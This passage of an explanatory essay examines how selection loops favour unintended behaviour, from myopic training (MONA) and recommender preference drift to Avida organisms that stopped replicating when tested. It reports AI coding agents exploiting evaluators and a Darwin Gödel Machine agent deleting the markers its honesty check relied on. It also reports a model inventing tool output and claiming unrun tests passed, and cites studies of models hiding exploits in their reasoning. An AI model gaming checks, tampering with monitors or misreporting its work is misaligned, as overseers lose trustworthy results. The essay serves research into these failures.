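The other control had no outer loop. The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it, again with no weight on future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, they learned to cooperate most of the time. Because an agent usually repeats its last action, its estimate for each action comes mostly from steps that followed that same action, which made cooperation and defection look about equally good. The result depended on a contrived start, in which the first move followed cooperation and the agent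 had an artificial memory of a badly rewarded defection. Without that start, the agents always learned to defect. Still, the result shows that a learning rule can fail to be myopic even if its designer gives future rewards no weight and nobody selects among the learners.

Selection can also favour a different learning rule. McAvoy (2022) studied repeated two-player games between selfish learners, which adjust their behaviour only to raise their own payoffs and can both end up worse off. When selection acted on long-run payoffs, it favoured learning rules that also gave weight to the other player's interests.

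### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a site that recommends news articles to ten types of user. Loyal types visit more often. A small neural network predicts which of ten types of article the visitor will click, and the site puts one at the top. Seeing an article always makes that type of user more interested in its topic, and changes their loyalty according to how much it interests them. Twenty recommenders each ran their own copy of the site, starting with the same users. In 20 trials, the outer loop ranked the recommenders by accuracy every ten steps and copied the best ones, without tuning any settings. The researchers compared these with trials that had the same random seeds but no outer loop.

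With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner. The mix of users and their interests both changed faster, and interests also changed more overall. These results don't show that selection revealed an incentive, because an accurate recommender shows users more of what they like, which changes them anyway in this simulation. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Selection was associated with larger shifts only above 60% accuracy, and with smaller shifts at low accuracy. They suggest that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the incentive. However, this comparison is imperfect because accuracy is partly a result of the shift, since it is easier to make accurate recommendations once the audience has narrowed to one type of user.

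A later experiment gives better evidence that selection was responsible. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) ran a slightly modified version of the simulation with 100 random seeds and changed how the outer loop scored the recommenders. One variant scored each recommender as if users' preferences had never changed. The recommenders still learned by gradient descent, but preferences drifted less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Since the change was to the outer loop's score, selection on the ordinary score had probably caused some of the original drift.

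This kind of score is called a path-specific objective because it ignores any benefit that comes from changing what the designer wants to protect. Two other variants estimated how preferences would have changed without the recommender's influence, and worked about as well. All three added less than 15% to the training time. None stopped the drift completely, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift.

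How far this applies to real sites is uncertain. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that myopic recommenders also influence users' preferences, though less than those that optimise long-term engagement. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) suggests that repeated retraining and tuning could act as an outer loop that pushes even myopic recommenders towards whatever long-term manipulation most increases profits. This conjecture is reasonable, but outsiders can rarely check it because most popular platforms keep their recommenders secret.

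### Moving learners between environments

To hide the incentives again, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping. Each learner starts in its own copy of the environment and moves to the next copy after every step. If there are more copies than steps in the interval, no learner returns to a copy before the next ranking.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator still gives up 1/2, but the benefit of 1 now goes to the next learner to arrive. Since the outer loop ranks learners against one another, cooperating lowers a learner's own score and raises a rival's. Swapping brought behaviour in both simple tests close to what it had been without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Perhaps chance has more influence in such a small population, or the rival who benefits is often a recent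 copy of the cooperator.

Swapping works by breaking the link between a learner's sacrifice and the later benefit to its lineage. Selection can favour a sacrifice only if enough of the benefit goes to the lineage that made it. If all the learners shared one environment, for example, a cooperator's sacrifice would help every learner equally, and the cooperator would still bear the loss.

On the news site, swapping didn't help. The copies start with identical users, but the recommenders change those users differently in each copy, so a recommender that has adapted to one audience keeps being moved to others. Swapping mainly made learning harder without population-based training, and had no significant effect on the speed or size of the shifts with it.

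Farquhar, Carey and Everitt found that swapping slowed learning, so it looked effective early on, but it eventually led to more drift in preferences. Recommenders exposed to many audiences became more accurate, and accurate recommenders change users' preferences faster. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that swapping weakens the incentive without removing it, because learners keep returning to the same copies. A return visit after the next ranking still matters, because a successful lineage lasts through many rankings.

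### Recent work on myopic training

The most prominent recent proposal for myopic training is Google DeepMind's MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). MONA trains an agent on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning takes account of all the rewards that follow. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if each step looks good to the overseer.

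MONA is designed to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps. In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward was high even though its code was bad. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

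The protection depends on keeping actual outcomes out of the overseer's approval. In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan. When the researchers based approval of the rewritten text on the decision a frozen model made from it, the model being trained learned to convey nationality through the text's tone, and the reward hacking came back.

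An outer loop could select for long-term outcomes even when training does not. Suppose a developer trains 20 models with MONA on the programming task and keeps the few with the highest total reward. MONA does not reinforce writing easy tests for their effect on whether later code passes. But a model that happens to write easy tests will tend to score higher, so the developer is more likely to keep it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues do not test this. They chose training settings that worked for both MONA and ordinary RL and did not tune them to maximise any particular quantity, so their results are little evidence about the effects of stronger selection.

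They acknowledge that a myopic agent could set up a reward hack by accident and then exploit it, but consider this highly unlikely in the real world without explicit planning. This claim is more convincing for one agent than for a large population. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learning rule also gave agents no reason to cooperate, but the outer loop spread cooperation by copying agents that happened to cooperate.

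Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, followed up another of the original tasks but didn't add an outer selection loop either. An agent in a small grid world should push one box into a hole, but can block a camera and get paid for two. In the data released with the original study, agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward 91.5% of the time, and those trained with MONA and an ideal overseer never did. Heath replaced the ideal overseer with models that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best of these runs also had no hacking, but the agent did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the ideal overseer. (Heath's training runs were very short, at most 3,072 steps against about a million in the original.)

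A natural way for a developer to raise that 11.9% would be to try many overseers and settings and keep the best. If the developer judged the resulting agents by measured reward, this search would favour any that had happened to find the camera trick. Judging them by a trustworthy measure of intended behaviour would avoid this, but MONA is meant for situations where developers may not have one.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that language models' basic training, predicting text, is blind to consequences because a model's actions have no effect on the text it learns from. But when models train on text written by AI systems, one model's output can influence the training of later models, and selection can act through that influence.

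It is unclear how strong such selection would be in practice. *Knowing in Advance When an Evolutionary Outer Loop Will Not Help* (2026) estimates that evolutionary outer loops usually take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the inner loop. It analyses two cases and, after comparing an outer loop with methods that need less compute, recommends against building one in either case. Choosing between a few finished models takes much less compute, but it resembles using a small population with a very long interval between selections, the conditions under which Krueger and colleagues found the least cooperation.

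## How evolved populations exploit tests and simulators

The outer loop that spread cooperation among short-sighted learners can also spread exploits. It copies variants that score well, whether they do the task well or benefit from a bug in the scoring program, and no part of the process has to look for bugs.

Exploits are often easier to reach than real solutions. Suppose one random mutant in 10,000 uses a bug, and one in 10 million does the task properly. A population of 1,000 produces 100,000 mutants in 100 generations. About ten of them will use the bug, and there is about a 1% chance that any will do the task properly.

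Lehman and colleagues describe how Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The researchers wondered whether they would get a well-known design that steers by small corrections to the left and right, but many of the robots spun their way to the light instead. A very large range of settings makes these robots spin, whereas steering requires a delicate balance. Spinning wasn't an exploit, because it did get the robots to the light. But if many more designs lead to an exploit than to the intended behavior, a population will tend to reach the exploit first.

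### Organisms that stopped for the test

Avida, like Tierra, is a world of self-copying programs. Its organisms receive numbers as inputs, and those that perform certain tasks get to run their code faster, so they also replicate faster. Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand high mutation rates. Faster replication would have confounded the results, so he tried to stop it from evolving. Every time a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment. It removed mutants that replicated faster than their parents and returned the rest to the population.

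Replication rates stayed constant at first and then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some mutants had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. These mutants seemed not to replicate in the test, so the system let them through, and they then replicated faster than their parents in the ordinary environment.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random distribution of inputs as the ordinary one. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. Organisms now used the randomness so that they performed only some of the time the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test, and if it got through, it replicated faster outside.

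Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test. He tracked replication rates along each lineage in the ordinary environment and removed any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Organisms could no longer gain by behaving differently in the test, because the system now directly measured the behaviour Ofria wanted to prevent.

Lehman and colleagues say that the organisms "evolved to recognize those inputs", but this need not involve any representation of being tested. A program only needs a branch that stops when a particular number arrives. Such a branch would normally be useless, but it became valuable because Ofria's test removed fast mutants only if they showed their speed.

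### A toy model of the randomized test

A toy model, much simpler than Avida, shows why it can pay to perform a task only some of the time. Suppose an organism performs the task with probability p, independently in the test and outside it. It passes the test only if it doesn't perform there, so it passes with probability 1 − p. Once through, it replicates at a rate of 1 + sp, where s is the bonus for always performing. Its expected fitness is

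W = (1 − p)(1 + sp)

With s = 3, an organism that always performs replicates four times as fast as one that never does, but it never passes the test:

| Probability of performing, p | Chance of passing | Replication rate if it passes | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The best value of p is (s − 1)/(2s), which is 1/3 when s = 3. It approaches 1/2 as the bonus s grows, and it is zero if s is 1 or less. So in this model, performing some of the time helps only if always performing would more than double the replication rate.

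With fixed inputs, an organism could skip the task in the test and always perform it outside, for a fitness of 4. Randomizing the inputs cuts the highest possible fitness to 1.33, which is still better than never performing the task. If each organism had to pass two independent tests, it would do best by performing the task one time in nine, for a fitness of about 1.05. With three tests, never performing it would be best.

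The model tests every organism in every generation, whereas Ofria's system tested only new mutants. A lineage that passed the test once in Ofria's system could therefore copy itself untested until its next mutation, which probably gave evasion a larger advantage in Avida than in this model.

### Physics, scoring rules and missing tests

In another case collected by Lehman and colleagues, the population exploited a flaw in a physics simulator. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, which was suspicious because the problem seemed hard. A large enough braking force overflowed the computer's number format and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, even though the program would have been disastrous on a real carrier.

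Sometimes the flaw is in the scoring rule rather than the simulated physics. Peter Krcah bred virtual creatures to jump and scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some creatures scored well by being tall towers that never moved. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now seemed to jump nearly ten times as well as before. They had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, and as they toppled head first, the foot of the pole swung up into the air. Both rules seemed to be reasonable definitions of jumping, but creatures could score well under either without jumping.

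Missing test cases cause similar trouble in software. GenProg, a system that repairs buggy programs by evolving them, scores each candidate by how many tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted. In another experiment, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched target outputs stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test program then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its peers.

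The candidate that deleted the files gained no advantage over its peers, because the deletion gave every program a perfect score. When all scores are equal, the covariance between any trait and the score is zero, so selection on the score stops.

Most of the exploits in the collection come from systems with an explicit fitness score. Avida is a mixed case because its organisms copied themselves but a written rule removed some of them. Tierra's parasites and Polyworld's cannibals had already shown that exploits can spread without any fitness score.

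The collection doesn't show how common exploits are. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. No one counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. Lehman and colleagues think the most common source of surprise in digital evolution is probably a gap between the intended and the actual selection criterion. Researchers can also suspect an exploit where there is none. When Babak Hodjat's system evolved a solution with seemingly too few rules to work, the experimenters expected to find an exploit, but the solution passed a test of every possible case.

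### Programs that language models write

Most recent systems of this kind select among programs that language models write. In an evolutionary coding agent, a model proposes a change to a program, an evaluator scores the result, and the system chooses which programs to modify next. The programs receive no reward signal and learn nothing. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which people have used to find new results in mathematics.

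Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran over 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. Programs frequently exploited the evaluator, although the study doesn't give a rate. One mathematician said that the system had "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". An evaluator checking the length of such a list would get whatever value the program set. Another mathematician often found that an experiment that seemed to be going well "was cheating". These exploits still appeared even though a second AI model checked each experiment for known loopholes before it began.

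Other exploits resemble GenProg's empty list. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes evaluators that were supposed to verify that a function was positive everywhere but tested only a finite set of points. A function can pass such a test and still be negative between those points.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used the open-source system OpenEvolve to evolve rules for deciding which parts of a text a language model should keep in its limited working memory. Two of the first four runs scored 95.6, the same as the model with no memory limit, because the evolved programs returned everything and the evaluator did not check how many items they kept. The researchers added that check. A later run produced a second exploit at iteration 1,264, so they discarded that program and reported the one from iteration 1,073.

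An exploit matters more in an evolutionary search than in a single attempt because later programs descend from the program that contains it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents, which makes the rest of the search nearly meaningless.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) selects among agents that write programs, including their own successors. It starts with one simple coding agent, made of ordinary code around a language model whose weights never change. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far, favouring those with high scores and few children. The parent reads the logs from its own evaluation, proposes an improvement, and edits a copy of its code. The child enters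 the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of problems on SWE-bench, a test made from real software bugs, compared with 20% for the first agent. The gain probably didn't come from exploiting the test, because the best agent also beat the first by 28.9% to 14.2% on Polyglot, a different coding test that wasn't used to select it.

The exploit appeared in a separate experiment, where the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call, followed by invented output, without calling the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that these fake logs became part of the agent's input, so it later treated its changes as having passed.

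Zhang and colleagues tested whether selection could fix this. They scored each agent on three SWE-bench problems, giving up to one point for not inventing any tool use and up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. To detect invented tool use, they checked the model's own text for special markers that the agent's code added to the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared there, the model must have been imitating a tool call. The agents were told not to change the markers and couldn't see the code that checked for them.

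In a run of 150 iterations, agent 96 scored 1.67 by keeping better records of tool use and deleting invented calls from the output, which partly solved the problem. Agent 114 got the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers that the check relied on, which left the problem unsolved. Because the system is more likely to pick high-scoring agents as parents, agent 114 was more likely to be picked than agent 96, other things being equal.

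Sakana AI, where some of the researchers work, says the researchers caught the exploit because the archive records every change in each lineage. Knowing exactly what a real solution should do also helped them.

It isn't clear that agent 114's parent meant to defeat the check. A comment in the edited code describes the change as "Use structured format instead of text markers", which is a routine kind of tidying. The edit broke an explicit instruction, but the parent couldn't see how the check worked. But Zhang and colleagues found that exploits were more frequent when they left the checking code visible, so at least some edits probably depended on reading it. Selection would favour careless and deliberate edits equally, because both get the same score.

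### Some numbers

Some studies of AI-written programs count exploits, which the older anecdotes don't. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) had agents speed up GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Automatic checks flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5%, as exploits. The most common exploit, found in 259 submissions, was to calculate at lower precision than the task required and convert the answer back at the end. Another 134 submissions replaced the timing functions so that the program seemed faster than it was. These figures include only the exploits that the checks caught, and they don't distinguish exploits that arose through selection from those an agent would have written on its first attempt.

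Exploits can greatly inflate a published result. The AI CUDA Engineer, an earlier Sakana AI system, evolved GPU kernels using a test script that some of the kernels exploited. When *EvoEngineer* (2025) retested Sakana AI's released kernels, the typical speedup fell from 1.13 times to 0.82 times, which is slower than the original code, and the number of successful tasks fell from 63 to 22. The comparison is rough because the company's original script wasn't public. The method still worked after the flaw was fixed, and a new run achieved a median speedup of 1.10 times. Sakana AI later released a more demanding test, described in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, partly because existing tests had loopholes.

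The broadest study so far is by Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* They recorded 121 runs of 100 iterations each, using four systems, five language models and 16 tasks, for a total of 10,672 different programs. Ten of the tasks came from AtCoder programming contests, which have public test cases and a separate private set for the final judging. The systems selected on public scores. Pelleriti and colleagues then ran the winning programs on the private tests and compared them with the programs each run had started from:

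| System | Runs scored | Public and private scores both rose | Public score rose but private score fell | No change in private score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Altogether, private scores rose in nine runs, fell in nine and didn't change in twelve. (Pelleriti and colleagues write that two of the four systems did worse on the private tests in at least 30% of cases, but by their counts it was three.) Six of the falls were small, and the other three were between 489 and 1,995 points on AtCoder's rating scale. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 points while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610, even though both had improved on the public tests.

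The private score can also fall without an exploit like the empty list. The most common edits in these runs adjusted numbers in the code, and a number that suits the public cases may suit the private ones less well. The outer loop treats such a number the same way as an exploit, because both raise the public score, which is the only one it uses.

A perfect score on the tasks used for selection can be misleading. *Harmony Harness* (2026) evolved the code around a language model that writes secure software. One variant completed all 30 selection tasks and blocked every attack on them, while the original code had a combined score of 46.7. The researchers called the perfect score an artifact and based their conclusions on tasks not used in the search. Their preferred version scored 86.7 on held-out tasks similar to those it evolved on, and 66.7 on less similar ones.

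### When a language model supplies the mutations

Random mutation makes changes without any information about the test, but a language model may have been given or trained on the task description, the scoring code, and many descriptions of how programmers cheat on tests. It can use this information to propose an exploit.

A model can write a complete exploit in one edit. Making a list that returns a false length, for example, takes several lines of code that are useless on their own, so random mutation would have to produce them all at once or keep the useless pieces by luck. Pelleriti and colleagues found that a winning program is typically only six edits away from the one its run began with on the mathematical tasks, and four on the contest problems. With so few edits, people have little chance to notice a lineage drifting towards an exploit.

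Ofria's organisms couldn't read the code that tested them, so hiding it would not have changed how often mutations arose. Hiding the checking code from the Darwin Gödel Machine did make exploits less frequent, but it didn't prevent them, because selection still favours an exploit that a model writes by accident.

Most evidence that models knowingly exploit tests comes from studies without an evolutionary loop. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that nearly every leading coding model it tested tried to exploit the scoring, despite an environment built to resist this. Some did so even when they could tell they were being tested. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found models whose written reasoning left out an exploit or presented it as legitimate. When these models later judged their own actions, they recognised it as an exploit but made excuses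 for it.

If models tend to write exploits, exploits can become common without selection, much as accuracy rose in the arithmetic market's neutral runs. A high exploit rate in an evolved population is therefore weak evidence about selection unless someone also runs a neutral control.

Removing an exploit may not get rid of it for long, either. For each of 36 edits that had set a new best score, Pelleriti and colleagues gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically recovered about 76% of the original score. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines models added were exact copies of lines the same lineage had deleted earlier. Pelleriti and colleagues didn't look at exploits separately, but if exploits behave like other ideas, a model that has produced one will probably produce it again after someone deletes the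 program that used it. A random mutation that occurs once in ten million copies would take much longer to return.

A model's knowledge can also work against exploits, since a model, unlike random mutation, can follow an instruction not to cheat. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that selected agents by a numerical grade. The researchers tested the agents on 38 combinations of GPU kernel and setting that hadn't been used in selection. Exploits became less frequent along the lineage, although selecting by grade might have been expected to favour agents that inflate their scores. The grade had never measured how often agents cheat, so the decline may be a correlated response, or the model may have tended to write more honest agents regardless of which ones survived. The researchers couldn't tell which of the many rewrites had caused it.

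## The level at which selection acts

Some wild mice carry a gene called t, and selection acts on it at three levels at once. It favors the gene among sperm but acts against it among individual males and among groups. According to Lewontin, when a male has one copy, about 85% of his effective sperm carry t, instead of the usual half. Males with two copies are sterile. Because one or two males dominate each small group of mice, a group sometimes has only sterile males, and then it dies out along with its t genes.

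What selection is optimizing in these mice depends on the unit of selection, the kind of thing whose differences in survival and copying drive the change. The same is true of artificial agents, where an outer loop that copies the best agent from each team can favour different behaviour from one that copies the best team.

Lewontin's three principles (variation, differences in reproduction, and resemblance between parents and offspring) still apply if we replace "individual" with "molecule", "population" or "species". In one experiment that Lewontin reviews, bare RNA molecules evolved in a test tube. When the mixture contained a chemical that slows copying, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0.

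But selection among populations is usually weaker than selection among individuals. Populations form and die out much less often than their members do, which gives selection fewer chances to act. Populations also tend to resemble their parent populations less closely than individuals resemble their parents. And a selfish mutant or immigrant can spread quickly through a cooperative population. Lewontin therefore expects selection among populations to matter most where populations are short-lived and start from a few founders.

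Until the 1960s, biologists often explained behaviour by its benefit to the group. V. C. Wynne-Edwards, for example, argued that animals limit their own numbers so that they don't exhaust their food. George Williams replied in 1966 with the rule that we should attribute an adaptation to no higher level than the evidence requires. A herd of deer is harder to catch if every deer runs fast, but selection among individual deer is enough to explain their speed. Williams also argued that alarm calls can spread because they save the caller's relatives, and that food shortages and the weather can limit a population without any restraint by its members. By the same rule, a team of AI agents that works well is not evidence of selection among teams, because someone may have selected each member separately.

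### Replicators and vehicles

Richard Dawkins distinguished replicators, which are anything of which copies are made, from the vehicles that house them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) quotes his description of a vehicle as "a machine programmed to preserve and propagate the replicators that ride inside it". Genes are replicators, while organisms and groups are both vehicles. In a review of Dawkins's work, Maynard Smith explains that an eye evolved for the benefit of the replicators responsible for it, so it is foolish to argue about whether a behaviour evolved for the benefit of the individual or the group. Dawkins does not mean that genes have purposes, and writes in *Replicators and Vehicles* that DNA isn't "for" anything.

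The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds four different questions behind arguments about the unit of selection:

1. What interacts with its surroundings as a whole, so that some copies spread and others don't?
2. What gets copied?
3. What benefits in the long run?
4. What has the adaptations?

In the arithmetic market, where language-model agents went bankrupt if their answers cost too much, these questions have different answers. An agent, consisting of a prompt, a language model and a bank balance, went bankrupt as a whole. Only the prompt passed to the next agent, so the long-run beneficiaries were lineages of prompts. The adaptation to token prices was silence, which appeared in the agents' behaviour. Selection could not act on the model's weights, although they were part of every agent, because all the agents used the same ones.

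The encyclopedia also distinguishes two meanings of "adaptation". Selection made dark peppered moths more common, but the ancestral population already included dark moths, whereas Darwin's finches evolved beaks that their ancestors did not have. Biologists sometimes call both changes adaptations and sometimes use the term only for the finches' beaks. Selection among groups can therefore change a population without giving the groups any new mechanisms of their own.

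### A Price equation for two levels

The Price equation splits evolutionary change into selection and transmission, and it doesn't matter what the parents are. We can treat whole groups as the parents. If group k has mean fitness Wₖ and mean trait value Zₖ, then

W × ΔZ = Cov(Wₖ, Zₖ) + E(Wₖ × ΔZₖ)

Here ΔZₖ is the difference between the group's mean and the mean of its members' offspring. Applying the equation again inside each group gives

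Wₖ × ΔZₖ = Covₖ(w, z) + Eₖ(w × Δz)

Substituting this into the equation for groups gives the two-level version:

W × ΔZ = Cov(Wₖ, Zₖ) + E[Covₖ(w, z)] + E(w × Δz)

The covariance between group means is selection between groups. The average of the covariances inside groups is selection within groups, and E(w × Δz) is transmission, as before. Groups count in the averages in proportion to their size.

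Suppose agents in a group share a resource, and restrained agents use less of it. Everyone in the group leaves 1 copy plus 2 times the restrained share of the group, but restrained agents leave 0.2 fewer because they give something up. Children always match their parents, so the transmission term is zero. There are two groups of ten:

| | Restrained at the start | Copies per restrained agent | Copies per unrestrained agent | Restrained among the offspring |
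|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2.4 | 2.6 | 19.2 of 24.4 (78.7%) |
| Group B | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 of 13.6 (17.6%) |
| Both | 10 of 20 (50%) | | | 21.6 of 38.0 (56.8%) |

Restraint becomes less common within each group but more common overall, because group A, where most agents are restrained, grows much faster. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats* notes that researchers have also studied it in experiments with engineered microbes.

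The groups' mean fitnesses are 2.44 and 1.36, and overall mean fitness is 1.9. The covariance between groups is 0.3 × 0.54 = 0.162. Inside each group, the covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.032. Dividing each covariance by 1.9 gives its effect on the restrained share. Selection between groups raises the share by 8.5 percentage points and selection within groups lowers it by 1.7, for a net rise of 6.8.

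If the groups never mix, this success is temporary. With unlimited room to grow, the overall share of restrained agents peaks at about 70% after five generations, when nearly all the agents belong to group A. Restraint is still declining inside group A, so the overall share falls below half by generation 16 and eventually approaches zero. If the food supply instead limits each group to ten agents, group A can't outgrow group B, and the overall share falls to 48.2% in the first generation.

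Mixing doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose all the offspring enter one large pool, which then splits at random into new groups of ten. A restrained agent makes up a tenth of its group, so its own restraint gains it 2 × 1/10 = 0.2 copies, exactly as many as it loses by being restrained. On average, restraint neither spreads nor declines. It would spread if the random groups were smaller and decline if they were larger. *The role of the ecological scaffold* (Jones, Meynell and colleagues, 2023) explains that random regrouping leaves only chance differences between groups, and so can't support altruism that leaves the altruist worse off overall. That kind of altruism requires altruists to be grouped together more often than by chance, which can happen when all the founders of a new group come from the same old group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, models of group selection before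 1978 assumed a common pool instead, which biased their results against group selection.

### Two descriptions of the same change

The total selection in this example, 0.162 − 0.032 = 0.130, can be split another way. Being restrained lowers an agent's fitness by 0.2, and the restrained share of its group raises it by 2 times that share. The variance of the share between groups is 0.09, and the variance of restraint among all the agents is 0.25. Total selection is therefore 2 × 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.25, which is again 0.130.

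Dividing that by 0.25 gives 0.36 × 2 − 0.2, which has the form of Hamilton's rule from the theory of kin selection. Under this rule, altruism spreads if relatedness times benefit is greater than cost. Relatedness here is 0.36, the fraction of the variation in restraint that lies between groups. The agents need not share a recent ancestor, as long as restrained agents tend to be grouped with other restrained agents.

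*Price's equation made clear* concludes that kin selection and group selection are two ways of thinking about the same process, and that decades of fierce debate were largely over nothing. Most modellers are more cautious. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, reviewed 94 modelling studies, 68 of which discussed whether the two approaches are equivalent. Twelve accepted equivalence without reservation and three rejected it. The other 53 held that it depends on the case, or that models with the same mathematics can still explain different things.

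The two-level equation can overstate how much selection acts on groups. Suppose a trait raises its carrier's fitness from 1.0 to 1.2 and affects nobody else. With the same two groups, selection between groups is 0.018 and selection within them is 0.032. So 36% of the selection appears to act on groups, although belonging to a group makes no difference to anyone's fitness. Contextual analysis avoids this error by testing whether the make-up of a group still affects an agent's fitness once we take the agent's own trait into account. Here it doesn't, so the analysis shows no group effect. The philosopher Samir Okasha, who examined both methods in a 2006 book on levels of selection, found neither suitable for every case but thought that contextual analysis may usually be better.

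Okasha also distinguishes two kinds of multilevel selection. In the first, we count individuals, and groups matter because they affect how many offspring their members leave. In the second, we count groups, and a group succeeds by lasting or founding new groups. The restraint example is of the first kind. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* (Gardner, 2015) argues that a properly genetic theory removes the need for this distinction.

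Gardner also shows why selection between groups seldom produces groups that look well designed. The change in average group fitness due to selection equals the genetic variance in group fitness only if there is no selection within groups. Otherwise, selection may favour traits that harm the group. Groups therefore look designed to maximize their own fitness only when there is almost no selection within them, for instance because all the members are clones.

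### Restraint and cannibalism

The myxoma virus is one of the clearest natural cases of restraint. When people introduced it to Australia to control rabbits, it killed more than 99% of those it infected, but the proportion fell over the following years. The rabbits had evolved resistance, and virus from the wild was also less deadly to laboratory rabbits that had never been exposed to it. Lewontin treats the viruses in each rabbit as a group. Mildness gives a virus no advantage over others in the same rabbit. But mosquitoes spread the virus and don't bite dead rabbits, so a strain that kills its host quickly has little time to spread. Lewontin predicted that the virus would stop becoming milder if people introduced a rabbit flea that could carry it away from a dead host.

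In the 1970s, Michael Wade tested selection among groups of flour beetles. Each population began with 16 adults, and he counted the adults after 37 days. In one treatment the largest populations supplied the founders for the next round, and in another the smallest did. After nine rounds, populations in the first treatment were several times as large as those in the second.

Flour beetles eat one another's eggs and young, and when Wade selected for small populations, more cannibalism was part of how they stayed small. A biologist of Wynne-Edwards's time might have expected the beetles to limit their own breeding instead. Wade's rule favoured groups with few adults regardless of the cause, so selecting groups produced something very like an exploit of the rule.

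Hens in crowded cages peck one another, sometimes to death, and selecting the hens that lay the most eggs can favour those that do well at their cage-mates' expense. In an experiment that began in 1982, William Muir housed related hens together and selected or rejected each family as a group. Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the fourth, about the same as for unselected hens living alone. Because the cage-mates were relatives, kin selection and group selection describe this result equally well.

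*Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* gives animal husbandry as an example of how selecting groups ties each member's success to the group's, and notes that the members don't have to understand the process. This was true of Muir's hens. Wade's beetles were also selected as groups, but they became no gentler, because selecting groups reduces harm inside a group only when that harm lowers the group's score.

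Researchers have also studied altruism in Avida, the world of self-copying programs in which some organisms evolved to stop replicating during a test. In *Suicidal selection* (2019), Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria tested whether single-celled organisms could evolve to destroy themselves. Biologists had suggested that this might need something more than kin selection, such as a sudden change in the environment, but in Avida kin selection was enough. Self-destruction was more beneficial when it gave resources to nearby kin than when it injured organisms that weren't kin, though giving resources worked over a narrower range of rules for who counts as kin.

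*Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting* compared ways of choosing whom to help. Some organisms helped close relatives, others helped those with similar code, and others could tell exactly who carried the gene for altruism. Selection always favoured the most accurate method available. Altruism that evolves this way therefore goes to whoever is likely to carry the same code, rather than to everyone.

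*Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model* describes simulated organisms that form colonies without an experimenter to group them. Altruists tend to become less common within each colony, so altruism can persist in the model only if selection among colonies offsets that decline.

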